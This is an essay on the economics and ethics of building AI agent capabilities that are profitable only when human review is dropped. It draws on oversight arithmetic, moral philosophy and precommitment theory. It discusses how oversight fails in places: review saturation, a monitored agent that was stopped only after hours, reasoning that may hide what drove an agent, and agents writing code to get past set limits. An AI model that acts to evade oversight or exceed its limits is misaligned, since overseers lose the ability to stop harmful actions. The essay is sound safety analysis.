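# Do AI developers have a duty not to build capabilities that pay only without safeguards?

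## What it means for an AI capability to pay only without safeguards

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run code, change files, send messages or spend money on someone's behalf. Much of its commercial appeal is that it can do these things faster and in greater quantity than people can. The usual way to make such a system safe is to add safeguards, which are checks by a person or a machine that can stop or correct an action before it does serious harm. Checks take time and money, and for some capabilities they take so much that little of the advantage remains. Whether developers have a duty not to build such capabilities is an ethical question, but it is also partly an economic one, because the answer depends on what the checks cost and who bears the losses when nobody makes them.

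### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents together perform 3,000 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes to understand one action and decide whether to allow it. That number of actions is realistic for a small fleet of agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents and counted 432,510 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) in 2,783 hours of agent working time. That is about 155 calls an hour per agent, so about twenty agents working without pause would make 3,000 calls an hour.

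Reviewing everything takes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, for each hour of agent work. The company can hire 100 reviewers, or keep one and let the agents wait, which limits the fleet to 30 actions an hour. The reviewed fleet would still be twice as fast as an employee who needs four minutes to do each action by hand, but a hundred times slower than a rival's identical fleet running without review.

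The one reviewer could instead check a sample of 30 actions an hour and leave the other 2,970 to run. The fleet then keeps nearly all its speed, but the chance of catching a fault depends on how common it is. A fault that occurs in one action in twenty has a 79 per cent chance of turning up in the first hour's sample, and the company can then fix its cause. A fault that occurs in one action in a thousand has a 3 per cent chance. Over a forty-hour week the sample will probably catch at least one of these rarer faults, but about 120 will have occurred by the end of that week. Sampling is therefore decent quality control, but hardly a safeguard against faults that do serious harm the first time they occur.

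A firm that stops reviewing entirely saves only one more salary. Nearly all of the advantage comes from giving up full review, so a firm can gain it and still truthfully say that people review its agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from the leading AI companies' own disclosures that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do inside those companies.

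Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the constraint generally as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the review time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. When VL exceeds C, the fraction C/(VL) is the share of the needed review that can be done. In the example it is 60/6,000, or one per cent. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis and offers it for patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people submit. Applying it to a company's own agents is an extension, and the fit is imperfect because a company can always reduce its agents' output, though it then gives up the speed it bought them for.

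How much review is worth paying for depends on the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of minimising cost. Let a be the share of actions that run unreviewed, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa).

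If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread and h is below c, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of one. If h is 0.3c and β is 1.5, this share is 0.78, so the operator reviews about a fifth of the actions.

Suppose, using invented prices, that two minutes of review cost $2, each of the fleet's actions earns the company $1, and one action in a thousand does $10,000 of damage, so h is $10. If the company bears the damage, its cheapest policy, ignoring any spread of errors, is to review everything. It would then lose $1 on every action, so it should not run the fleet. But if the damage falls on other people, the unreviewed fleet earns the company $3,000 an hour while costing them $30,000. The fleet then pays only without the safeguard, because the company does not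 pay for the damage.

### The test, and two senses of "used well"

A capability is *safeguard-incompatible* when it is worth building without safeguards but scarcely worth building with them. Almost every safeguard has some drawback for operators, so a capability belongs in this class only if safeguards remove all or nearly all of the advantage it gives over rivals. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) comes close to this test when it observes that oversight can undermine the "core value proposition" of agents, which is their ability to operate autonomously. Accepting that loss does not guarantee protection, since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that the quality of review falls when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

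Whether a capability passes the test depends on the use, the rivals and the safeguards available at the time. If every competitor also had to review every action, the fleet above might well be worth building, since it would still beat hand labour. It might also fall outside the class if only its irreversible actions needed review. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and classed only 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible. At that rate the fleet would produce 24 irreversible actions an hour, which one person could review in 48 minutes while everything else runs.

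This is a serious objection to treating fast agents as a single class, but it holds only if something picks out the right 24 actions beforehand and somebody notices the reversible mistakes in time to reverse them. The figure is also an average from one company's traffic, as classified by Claude. In securities trading or an attack on a computer network, a large share of the actions may be irreversible, and selecting among them would save much less.

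Much of the argument over such capabilities depends on what "used well" means. Defenders of a new technology often say that it will do good if people use it well. This can mean competitive use, in which a company gets all the speed it paid for, or responsible use, in which somebody or something can stop a harmful action in time. Usually one way of using a technology can satisfy both senses. With a safeguard-incompatible capability, no single way of running the system can provide both the promised benefits of competitive use and the reassurance of responsible use.

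When a capability pays only without safeguards, even honest customers have a reason to switch the safeguards off. Ordinary dual-use technology, which serves both harmless and harmful ends, does not have this problem. A firm that makes DNA to order, for example, can screen its orders for dangerous sequences and still sell DNA. Honest customers lose little from the screening, so the dispute is mostly about who should have access and on what terms.

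### Four routes into the class

*Speed* is the plainest way a capability can lose its value under safeguards. Its actions take effect before a person could judge them, and slowing the system down removes the reason to have it. Quick detection is not enough if the response is slow. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. At the pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, a single agent would make nearly 400 tool calls in that time.

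The pressure to remove the person follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the stages nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. Zhu and colleagues found that sessions spent 92.3 per cent of their time waiting for the human, or 64.3 per cent if each pause is capped at an hour. Using the lower figure, a session would run 1.6 times faster if the model and its tools took no time at all, and 2.8 times faster if the human waits were removed instead. Much of that waiting was people reading, typing or deciding what to ask for next, so the total overstates the delay caused by safeguards.

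A system that runs too fast for human oversight can still pay with safeguards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel-injector pumps, for which engineers can specify the relevant conditions in advance and build in the limits. Nobody can write such a specification for an agent doing open-ended work. How far machine checks can replace human review of such an agent is a separate question.

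*Volume* is a different problem, because a person could judge any one action in time but there are too many to judge them all. Programmers propose software changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before merging them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a count of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. It also cites a vendor's data on 22,000 developers, in which median time in review rose by 441.5 per cent and merges without any review rose by 31.3 per cent between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption.

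*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. After ten months, output per engineer had nearly doubled. Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and a larger share of human approvals came without comment. Yet engineers reversed merged changes at the same rate as before. This may be because much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or because the damage had not yet appeared. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than their reviewers can check it, and warns that this can begin long before any particular failure. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity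 postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

*Long unsupervised tasks* pay because nobody has to watch the agent. A reviewer who arrives at step 400 must reconstruct much of what came before, and an early mistake may have affected later steps by then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. However, many useful systems run under closer supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

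On the hardest tasks, AI agents can produce far more text than a person could read. For a proof about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what they generated. A computer could verify the finished proof, so nobody had to read all that text to trust the mathematics, but most long tasks don't produce a result that is so easy to check.

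*Reasoning that people cannot read* prevents effective review even when the reviewer has unlimited time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. If a model performs best when it reasons in a form nobody can follow, its developer has to choose between performance and understanding. Opacity is a lesser problem when the developer doesn't face that choice. For example, the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected held the agents' reasoning only in encrypted form, but decrypting it would presumably not make the agents perform worse.

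### Where the person stands, and when a duty binds

A person *in the loop* approves each action, a person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and a person *out of the loop* does neither. Users tend to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it proceed without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

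Human oversight requires that people can understand, question and halt what a system does in time for it to matter, so putting a person in the loop is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues describe how someone who faces a stream of approval requests stops reading them closely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, has a similar effect. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

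The disputed duty is *ex ante*, meaning that it applies before the capability exists. It resembles a duty not to dig a pit across a footpath, rather than a duty to fence the pit afterwards. Most versions also treat the duty as *pro tanto*, meaning that it has real weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it, just as someone may break a promise to meet a friend when a stranger needs an ambulance. A person can therefore accept the duty and still think that some emergency would justify building the capability.

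It also matters which act the duty forbids. Researching a capability means finding out whether and how it could work, and building it means making a system that has it. Releasing it means giving other people access, and using it means applying it to real tasks. Years can separate these acts for a medicine, but AI companies use their newest models internally before release, and much of that work is developing the next ones. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of roughly 30,000 agents at work there at any one time in August 2026. A rule that covered only release would not apply to those agents. A rule on use would, but it would also restrict building, since much of what such agents do is develop new models.

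### Four positions

Some hold that developers should refuse to build capabilities that pay only without safeguards, because nobody should use them in the only way that recovers their cost. Manheim and Homewood cite a related argument that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general systems.

Others argue that developers should precommit by removing or penalising some of their later options now, because they can expect to choose badly once the capability exists and rivals are pressing them.

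A different view is that whoever drops the safeguards is to blame, and that building the system is not itself wrong, because it can run with or without them.

According to the argument from defensive necessity, a developer sometimes has to build the capability because nothing less dangerous would protect against an attacker.

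## The case for refusing to build

If a developer can foresee that it or its customers will drop a system's safeguards once the system exists, that counts against building it. Because the developer expects the system to be run improperly, it cannot defend building it by saying that it would be safe if run properly. This is the strongest argument for refusing to build, and it doesn't rely on any special view of AI. It depends instead on how far people should take their own predictable failures into account, which moral philosophers have disagreed about for half a century.

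### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from the philosopher Holly Smith. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask somebody else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no offer at all. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but she won't write them even if she agrees to.

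The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes *actualists* as holding that people ought to choose the act that would turn out best, given what they would go on to do. On this view Procrastinate ought to decline, because agreeing would leave the student with nothing. *Possibilists* hold that people ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to them over the rest of their lives. Procrastinate's best course is to agree and then write the comments, so on this view she ought to agree. Both sides accept that she can write the comments, but they disagree about whether her not doing so later should affect what she ought to do today.

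These philosophers were writing about individuals, and applying the case to AI developers is an extension, but the options line up closely:

| Outcome | Professor Procrastinate | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and comments | Builds and keeps the safeguards |
| Second best | Declines | Does not build |
| Worst | Agrees and does not comment | Builds and drops the safeguards |

If the developer would drop the safeguards, actualists conclude that it ought not to build the capability. Possibilists conclude that it ought to build the capability and keep the safeguards, however likely it is to drop them.

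The main objection to possibilism is that someone who acts on it can bring about the worst outcome. It implies that a firm certain to strip out its safeguards ought still to build, no matter how many people would get hurt, so long as it could have kept the safeguards. A related objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well would surely advise her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. This answer is consistent, but it leaves possibilism with little to offer a regulator or a company's safety staff, whose job is to give advice. On Feldman's own account, they should tell a firm that would strip out its safeguards not to build.

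A better reply for possibilists is to distinguish unconditional duties from conditional ones. Procrastinate's unconditional duty is to agree and comment, but given that she won't comment, she ought to decline. Michael McKinsey developed this idea into a scale of duties. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people, or press none and kill nobody. If he presses the third, he fails in his first duty, to press none, and also in lesser duties to press the first or second instead. A developer that builds a system and drops its safeguards similarly fails twice, since it neither keeps them nor refrains from building. A possibilist who accepts this agrees in practice with the actualist about what a developer should do once it knows that the safeguards will be dropped.

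The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because much of what a developer has to predict is other people's behaviour. Michael Zimmerman, another possibilist, holds that a person's obligations depend on what that person can control. A developer has only limited control over its customers, so possibilists can treat the customers' likely conduct as a fact about the world, much as a bartender would take into account the car keys in a drunk customer's hand. They need to ignore the prediction only where the developer itself would run the safeguards. Even then, a company is made up of many people, and those who approved the system may have left, or lost the argument, by the time somebody proposes to stop reviewing its actions.

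### Pleading one's own weakness

Actualism also has an awkward consequence, since it lets people escape duties by being unreliable. On this view, Procrastinate has no duty to help the student, but a conscientious colleague with the same abilities and the same free afternoon would have one. A company could likewise excuse itself from building a valuable medical system by saying it would be too greedy to run it safely.

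This objection matters less for safeguard-incompatible capabilities than it first seems. Procrastinate's excuse is objectionable because the student had some claim on her help. Hardly anybody thinks a developer owes the world a faster unsupervised agent, so a developer that refuses to build one is not escaping much of an obligation. The objection is stronger if there is a duty to build, as those who argue from defensive necessity believe.

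A harder case for actualism is a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, where both killings would be his own free choice. Actualists have to conclude that he ought to kill one today. Similarly, a laboratory might want to release an agent now with weak safeguards because, if it waits, it will give in to its investors and release the agent with none. If that prediction is true, actualism supports the early release. The same reasoning can therefore support refusal by one developer and release by another, and anyone who finds the murderer's excuse absurd should want a better theory than plain actualism.

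Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's version of actualism still lets a person's predicted failure affect what she ought to do now, but it excuses her less. They hold that Procrastinate ought to agree and comment, and also that she ought not to agree. This means rejecting the usual assumption that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. Jackson and Pargetter think that what a person ought to do depends on the set of options in question, so Procrastinate gets a different answer when she compares whole courses of action than when she compares only today's choices. A developer that declined to build because it couldn't trust itself would have chosen correctly today but still fallen short of what it ought to do overall. That seems about right, although it is less helpful to someone who wants a single instruction.

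*Securitism* is a middle position that Smith introduced and Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross developed. Securitists treat a person's future failure as fixed only if nothing she could decide now would prevent it. If Procrastinate could form a plan today that would get the comments written, she ought to agree and write them, and her laziness doesn't excuse her. If no such plan would work, she should decline, treating her future neglect as she would someone else's. Securitists can also give the murderer the obvious answer, that he should kill nobody, provided he can resolve today not to kill on either day.

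Two hypothetical companies show the difference. The first intends from the start to advertise human review and switch it off after the first quarter. It can change that plan, so its bad intention is no excuse. The second sincerely intends to keep the review, but its investors can replace its managers, and a rival is about to sell the same product without review. Whatever the managers decide today won't settle what the company does in two years. Securitists would tell them to treat the loss of review as a likely fact and, if the harm is serious enough, not to build. The second case is more typical of safeguard-incompatible capabilities, because the pressure to drop the safeguards comes from competition and does not depend on anyone's bad character.

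Critics, including Travis Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel, object that securitism still excuses people whose vices would defeat any resolution they could make. Ross found a different fault in Portmore's version. He imagines Sally, a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt, so that five years from now she will kill. The most she can ensure today is that she kills one person instead of two, although when the time comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's rule seems to permit the one killing in advance. Ross therefore requires people to do the best they can at each moment, treating as fixed only what they cannot control at that moment. On this view, a developer's prediction that its safeguards will be removed never permits it to remove them. A company that should not have built its system must still keep the safeguards on whenever it can.

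Possibilism excuses weakness too. Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who ought to give money to charity tomorrow. He will give it only if he spends tonight reading tedious moral philosophy, but he *could* play video games tonight and still give it. Possibilists have to count both plans as equally good and let him play. A possibilist company could likewise reason that it needs no arrangement for holding itself to its safeguards, because it is able to keep them without one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus about which of these views is right.

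### How sure a developer has to be

In all these examples the philosopher stipulates what the person would do. A developer has to make do with a probability. Let not building be worth 0, building and keeping the safeguards G, and building and dropping them −20. If p is the chance that the safeguards stay, the expected value of building is pG − 20(1 − p). This is at least zero only if

p ≥ 20/(G + 20).

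The numbers are invented to illustrate how fast the required confidence rises as the benefit of the safeguarded system shrinks. The last column is for a case where the safeguards must survive five separate yearly decisions, with the same chance of surviving each, and a single lapse causes the whole loss.

| Value with safeguards kept (G) | Chance of keeping them needed overall | Chance needed in each of five years |
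|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 92% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 99.8% |

A safeguard-incompatible capability has a small G, so its developer needs to be nearly certain but has unusually poor grounds for certainty. The less a system earns with safeguards compared with what it earns without them, the stronger the temptation to remove them. The agent fleet described earlier, for example, made money only without review.

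In this calculation, the philosophical dispute is over the value of p. Actualists use their estimate of it. Possibilists set p to 1 whenever the developer is able to keep the safeguards, so they favour building whenever G is above zero. Securitists set p to 1 only if a decision today would ensure that the safeguards are kept, and otherwise use their estimate.

Someone who wants to build can dispute each of the other numbers. G should measure the value to everybody, whereas the class is defined by a firm's advantage over its rivals. A fully reviewed fleet that works twice as fast as people do by hand may be quite valuable to its users even if it gives its owner no edge. If G is 10, a two-thirds chance is enough. The loss of 20 is also a guess. With G at 1, the required chance is 50 per cent for a loss of 1 and 99.5 per cent for a loss of 200. I suspect nobody can settle the size of this loss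 in the abstract, but most disputes about a particular system will come down to it. Valuing refusal at zero also depends on the assumption that nobody else will build the same thing if this developer refuses, which may well be false.

The builder's best reply is that the calculation ignores the possibility that a developer might scrap the system if it finds it can't afford the safeguards. Suppose, with G at 1, that there is a 60 per cent chance it keeps the safeguards, a 37 per cent chance it scraps the system and a 3 per cent chance it runs the system without them. The expected value is then 0.6 − 0.6, or zero, so building breaks even although the chance of keeping the safeguards is far below 95 per cent. The developer needs to be at least 20 times as likely to keep the safeguards as to drop them. This reply helps only a company that really would write off its investment, and the example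 ignores the cost of building the system.

### Avoiding conflicts of duty

The argument so far assumes that somebody will behave badly. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gives a reason to refuse that applies even to conscientious developers. She held that moral dilemmas are real. In an example that Greenspan (1983) uses to explain her view, a doctor ought to save each of two patients in equal need but can save only one. Marcus thought that moral rules were still consistent in such cases, because they could all be obeyed in some possible world. They can still guide action in the actual world if they include a second-order principle that people should arrange their lives and institutions to avoid such conflicts.

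A developer that sells a fast agent owes its customers the speed they paid for. It also owes the people the agent might harm a way to stop it in time. If the agent's speed is incompatible with that safeguard, the developer cannot meet both obligations, and it can work this out before it builds anything. Under Marcus's principle, as extended to this case, it should avoid putting itself in that position.

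In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) replied that consistent rules don't help a person whose duties conflict. A defence lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. It doesn't help her to know that these duties would never conflict if clients told the truth. McConnell adds that people often can't foresee a conflict. If two parents each promise a daughter a particular doll, and neither knows that the only shop in town has one left, a principle of avoiding conflicts is useless to them. The principle could also demand too much, since the surest way to avoid conflicting duties is to have hardly any. McConnell imagines a moral code that requires only silence and celibacy, which would produce very few conflicts but leave out most of what people think they owe one another.

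These are good reasons to treat Marcus's principle as pro tanto, but they do little to excuse the developer. Unlike the parents, the developer can calculate in advance that speed and review will conflict. Giving up one product is also not much like giving up promises and friendships.

An older and simpler idea behind this doesn't require anyone to believe in real dilemmas. It is wrong to make two promises that you know you can't both keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* traces this idea of a self-imposed dilemma to Thomas Aquinas and, more recently, Alan Donagan. A company makes two such promises when it offers both the speed of an unreviewed system and the safety of a reviewed one. Thomas Hill holds that morality requires even guilty people to act rightly from then on, so the company could not treat its original mistake as a reason to give up on the safeguards.

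A more serious limitation of Marcus's principle is that refusal is only one way to satisfy it. Engineers can sometimes remove the conflict instead. A lecture in *engineering ethics* from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, presents her principle as a reason to look for designs that provide both privacy and security. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, apply the same reasoning to contact-tracing apps. They argue that conflicts often stem from earlier decisions that people could have made differently, and that governments were wrong to present a choice between health and privacy. Several countries abandoned apps that gathered data centrally. Apps that warned people of exposure using a small amount of Bluetooth data and no central store did notably better with the European public.

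An AI developer could similarly try to invent a check that works as fast as its agent. If it succeeded, the capability would no longer be safeguard-incompatible, and this objection to building it would no longer apply. But the developer has to find the check before it builds the agent. If it builds the agent in the hope of finding a check later, it enters the conflict that Marcus wanted people to avoid, and will have to resolve it while customers are already relying on the agent's speed.

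### Designs that outlast their makers' intentions

John Forge, a philosopher of science, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons, but he relies on what designers cannot know about the future, whereas the argument from Procrastinate relies on what they can. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), Forge argues that it is wrong to take part in weapons research. Weapons are means of harming people, he reasons, so anyone who provides them needs a justification. Other people can use a weapon's design to make any number of copies for as long as the design survives. The designer's justification would have to cover what all of them do, and the designer has no way of knowing that.

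Forge had earlier discussed Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed his rifle in the 1940s to help Soviet soldiers defend their country. Armies, insurgents and criminals have since used tens of millions of rifles of that type in wars he could not have predicted. His motives may have been excellent, but they had no influence over who used the rifle in 1990. Forge extends the argument even to weapons for defence, so it directly conflicts with the case from defensive necessity.

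The point about lasting designs applies fairly well to AI. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy at almost no cost. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. A company that keeps them on its own servers has more control than Kalashnikov had, because it can withdraw the model from its customers. It has much less control over the method, because staff move to other firms and rivals can see from a successful product what is possible.

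Forge's point about ignorance applies less well to AI. A designer who can't foresee an invention's bad uses can't foresee its good ones either, so ignorance alone is no reason to stop. Forge also needs the premise that providing the means of harm requires a justification, which is plausible for weapons because they are designed to cause harm. But most unforeseen uses of a general AI model are probably harmless, and a ban on designing anything with unknown uses would also rule out the computer.

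Safeguard-incompatible capabilities fall somewhere in between. Their designers may know nothing about future users but still know that the system is profitable only when nobody can stop a harmful action. Because the harm would be a side effect rather than the purpose, Forge's reasoning supports a weaker conclusion here than it does for rifles. It implies that developers must justify building the capability, and that they need a stronger justification if they plan to give away the weights.

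### Fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for refusing one kind of AI system outright. The four of them worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines:

| Level | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | People |
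| Router | Chooses between paths that programmers have written | People decide how functions work, the system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | People decide what functions do, the system decides how to run them |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist, the system decides which to use, when and how |
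| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system |

To see how risk changes along this scale, they gathered statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values. They judged that risk rises with autonomy for nine of these values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. For the other five, such as efficiency and equity, they found that autonomy brings both new risks and new benefits.

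The argument is most useful where it explains the last step on the scale. At the first four levels, the developer controls the code an agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the last level, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it can keep inventing actions that the developer never imagined or set guardrails for, and some of these could breach security. Steps that are harmless one at a time may also do damage in combination.

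Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the danger of full autonomy with a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI, because it offers no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Some people hope that a far more general AI will solve hunger or climate change, but they argue that such a system should also remain under some human control.

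In the earlier calculation, they set G at about zero, so no degree of confidence short of certainty would justify building. But their evidence for such a low G is thin. They classified statements about agents, mostly from 2024, and did not compare how often agents at different levels of autonomy caused harm. They also report that agents become more helpful to their users as autonomy increases, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the highest level has no clear benefit.

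If a fully autonomous agent is one that writes and runs new code, as in the table, such agents have since become ordinary office software. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues logged do this routinely, and the company that He and colleagues followed got much more work from its engineers without having to reverse more of it. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule out rarer, more serious harms. A rule against all such agents would now block a good deal of useful software that agents write and people can check afterward.

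However, Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, in which a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". Many coding agents don't meet this definition, because they work in one folder or on an isolated machine and have to ask before they run certain commands. Under this definition, the prohibition covers only agents that can write code to get past the limits people set for them, and it remains reasonable.

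The rule is also much harder for a developer to apply. Whether it covers a given agent can depend on whether that agent runs on an isolated machine or has the company's passwords, and the customer often decides which. The answer can also change as models improve, because a restriction that contains a weak agent may not contain a stronger one. To obey the rule, a developer would have to predict how customers will set up the agent and what the agent will be able to do.

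The five-level scale also does not identify the capabilities that pay only without safeguards. A trading system that only chooses a share and an amount is at the level of a tool call, yet it may place a ruinous order before anyone can react, and slowing it down would make it worthless. A coding agent at the top of the scale can still save its user a week of work if it waits overnight for a colleague to review its code.

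## The case for binding oneself in advance

Another option for Professor Procrastinate is to agree to comment on the student's paper and give a colleague $5,000, which she gets back only if the comments arrive on time. If that were enough to make her write them, she could agree to help without putting the student's job at risk. This is called precommitment. A developer that doesn't trust itself to keep its safeguards could likewise arrange things now so that it cannot drop them later, or would lose too much if it did.

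### Schelling's bet and Elster's Ulysses

The idea came from the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls thinking of it in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit, so the buyer makes it his limit by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, and the seller, who can see the bet, has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

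Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote about a different use of binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. He does this to protect himself from a later self whose judgement he distrusts, not to influence the Sirens. An AI developer might bind itself to resist its own temptation or to change what its rivals do, and an arrangement that serves one purpose may be useless for the other.

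Many writers have compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes, as a way for a people to protect itself against its own unwise decisions. Elster once held this view but had come to doubt it by the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). His friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and pointed out that Ulysses had also put wax in the rowers' ears. He warned elsewhere that treating collectives as large individuals can be very misleading.

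In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. On the ship this is fairly easy, because he gave his instructions before the Sirens started singing. The question is harder in a company, because next year's board has the same legal authority as this year's, may be better informed, and pays the employees' salaries.

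*Ulysses Rebound*, a study of constitutional precommitment, names the two standard objections to the idea as the "non-bindingness problem" and the "binding-others problem". The first, which is the harder one for AI developers, is that an institution able to make a rule can usually repeal it. The second is that the rule binds people who did not make it. This matters less when those people are a company's future managers, since safeguards protect outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and more when a leading company lobbies to turn its own rules into law, because the law may then restrict smaller rivals.

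### Working the decision backwards

Game theorists analyse a promise by starting with the last choice and working back to the first. Suppose a system already exists, and its builder earns 1 by keeping the safeguards and 30 by dropping them. These numbers are invented, but a large gap of this kind makes a capability safeguard-incompatible. A builder that considers only its earnings will drop the safeguards, whatever it promised beforehand.

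A promise changes this only if breaking it is expensive. If the penalty is F, dropping the safeguards earns 30 − F, which is less than 1 only when F is above 29. If the builder expects punishment with probability q, the condition becomes

30 − qF < 1, or F > 29/q.

A penalty imposed half the time therefore has to exceed 58, and one imposed a tenth of the time has to exceed 290. Anyone who works this out before the system exists should ignore a promise of safeguards backed by a smaller penalty. That leaves a choice between not building the system and building it without safeguards.

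A builder that cares only about earnings would never volunteer for such a penalty, because it would rather earn 30 without safeguards than 1 with them. Precommitment appeals to people who count the harm to others today but expect their successors, or themselves under pressure, to stop counting it. Suppose they value running the system without safeguards at −20, as in the earlier calculation. Building it and being sure of keeping the safeguards is worth only 1 to them, so if the lawyers, auditors and insurers needed to make the promise binding cost more than that, they do better not to build. A product worth 20 with safeguards could cover the cost of an elaborate binding arrangement, but a safeguard-incompatible capability could hardly cover any.

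Penalties also weaken over time. If the builder's gain from dropping safeguards rises from 30 to 100 because a rival succeeds, a penalty of 29 no longer deters it. And if a contract partner can waive the penalty, the builder could pay that partner 10 to do so and still be 19 better off than if it paid the penalty. The people exposed to the harm would have no part in the deal.

### Stronger and weaker bindings

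*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a university lecture outline, lists several ways to make a commitment credible, such as burning bridges, delegating the decision and raising the cost of breaking one's word. A developer's options range from not building at all to simply making a public pledge:

| Form | Obstacle to dropping the safeguards | How the developer can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Not building | No system exists to run | Build it later, at full cost |
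| Technical limit | The system will not run without its checks | Re-engineer or retrain it |
| Contract | A customer, insurer or investor can claim damages | Pay, or renegotiate |
| Law | A regulator can fine the company or stop the system | Lobby, relocate or accept the fine |
| Outside veto | An independent body has to agree | Persuade or replace its members |
| Public pledge | The company loses trust and perhaps staff | Publish a new version |

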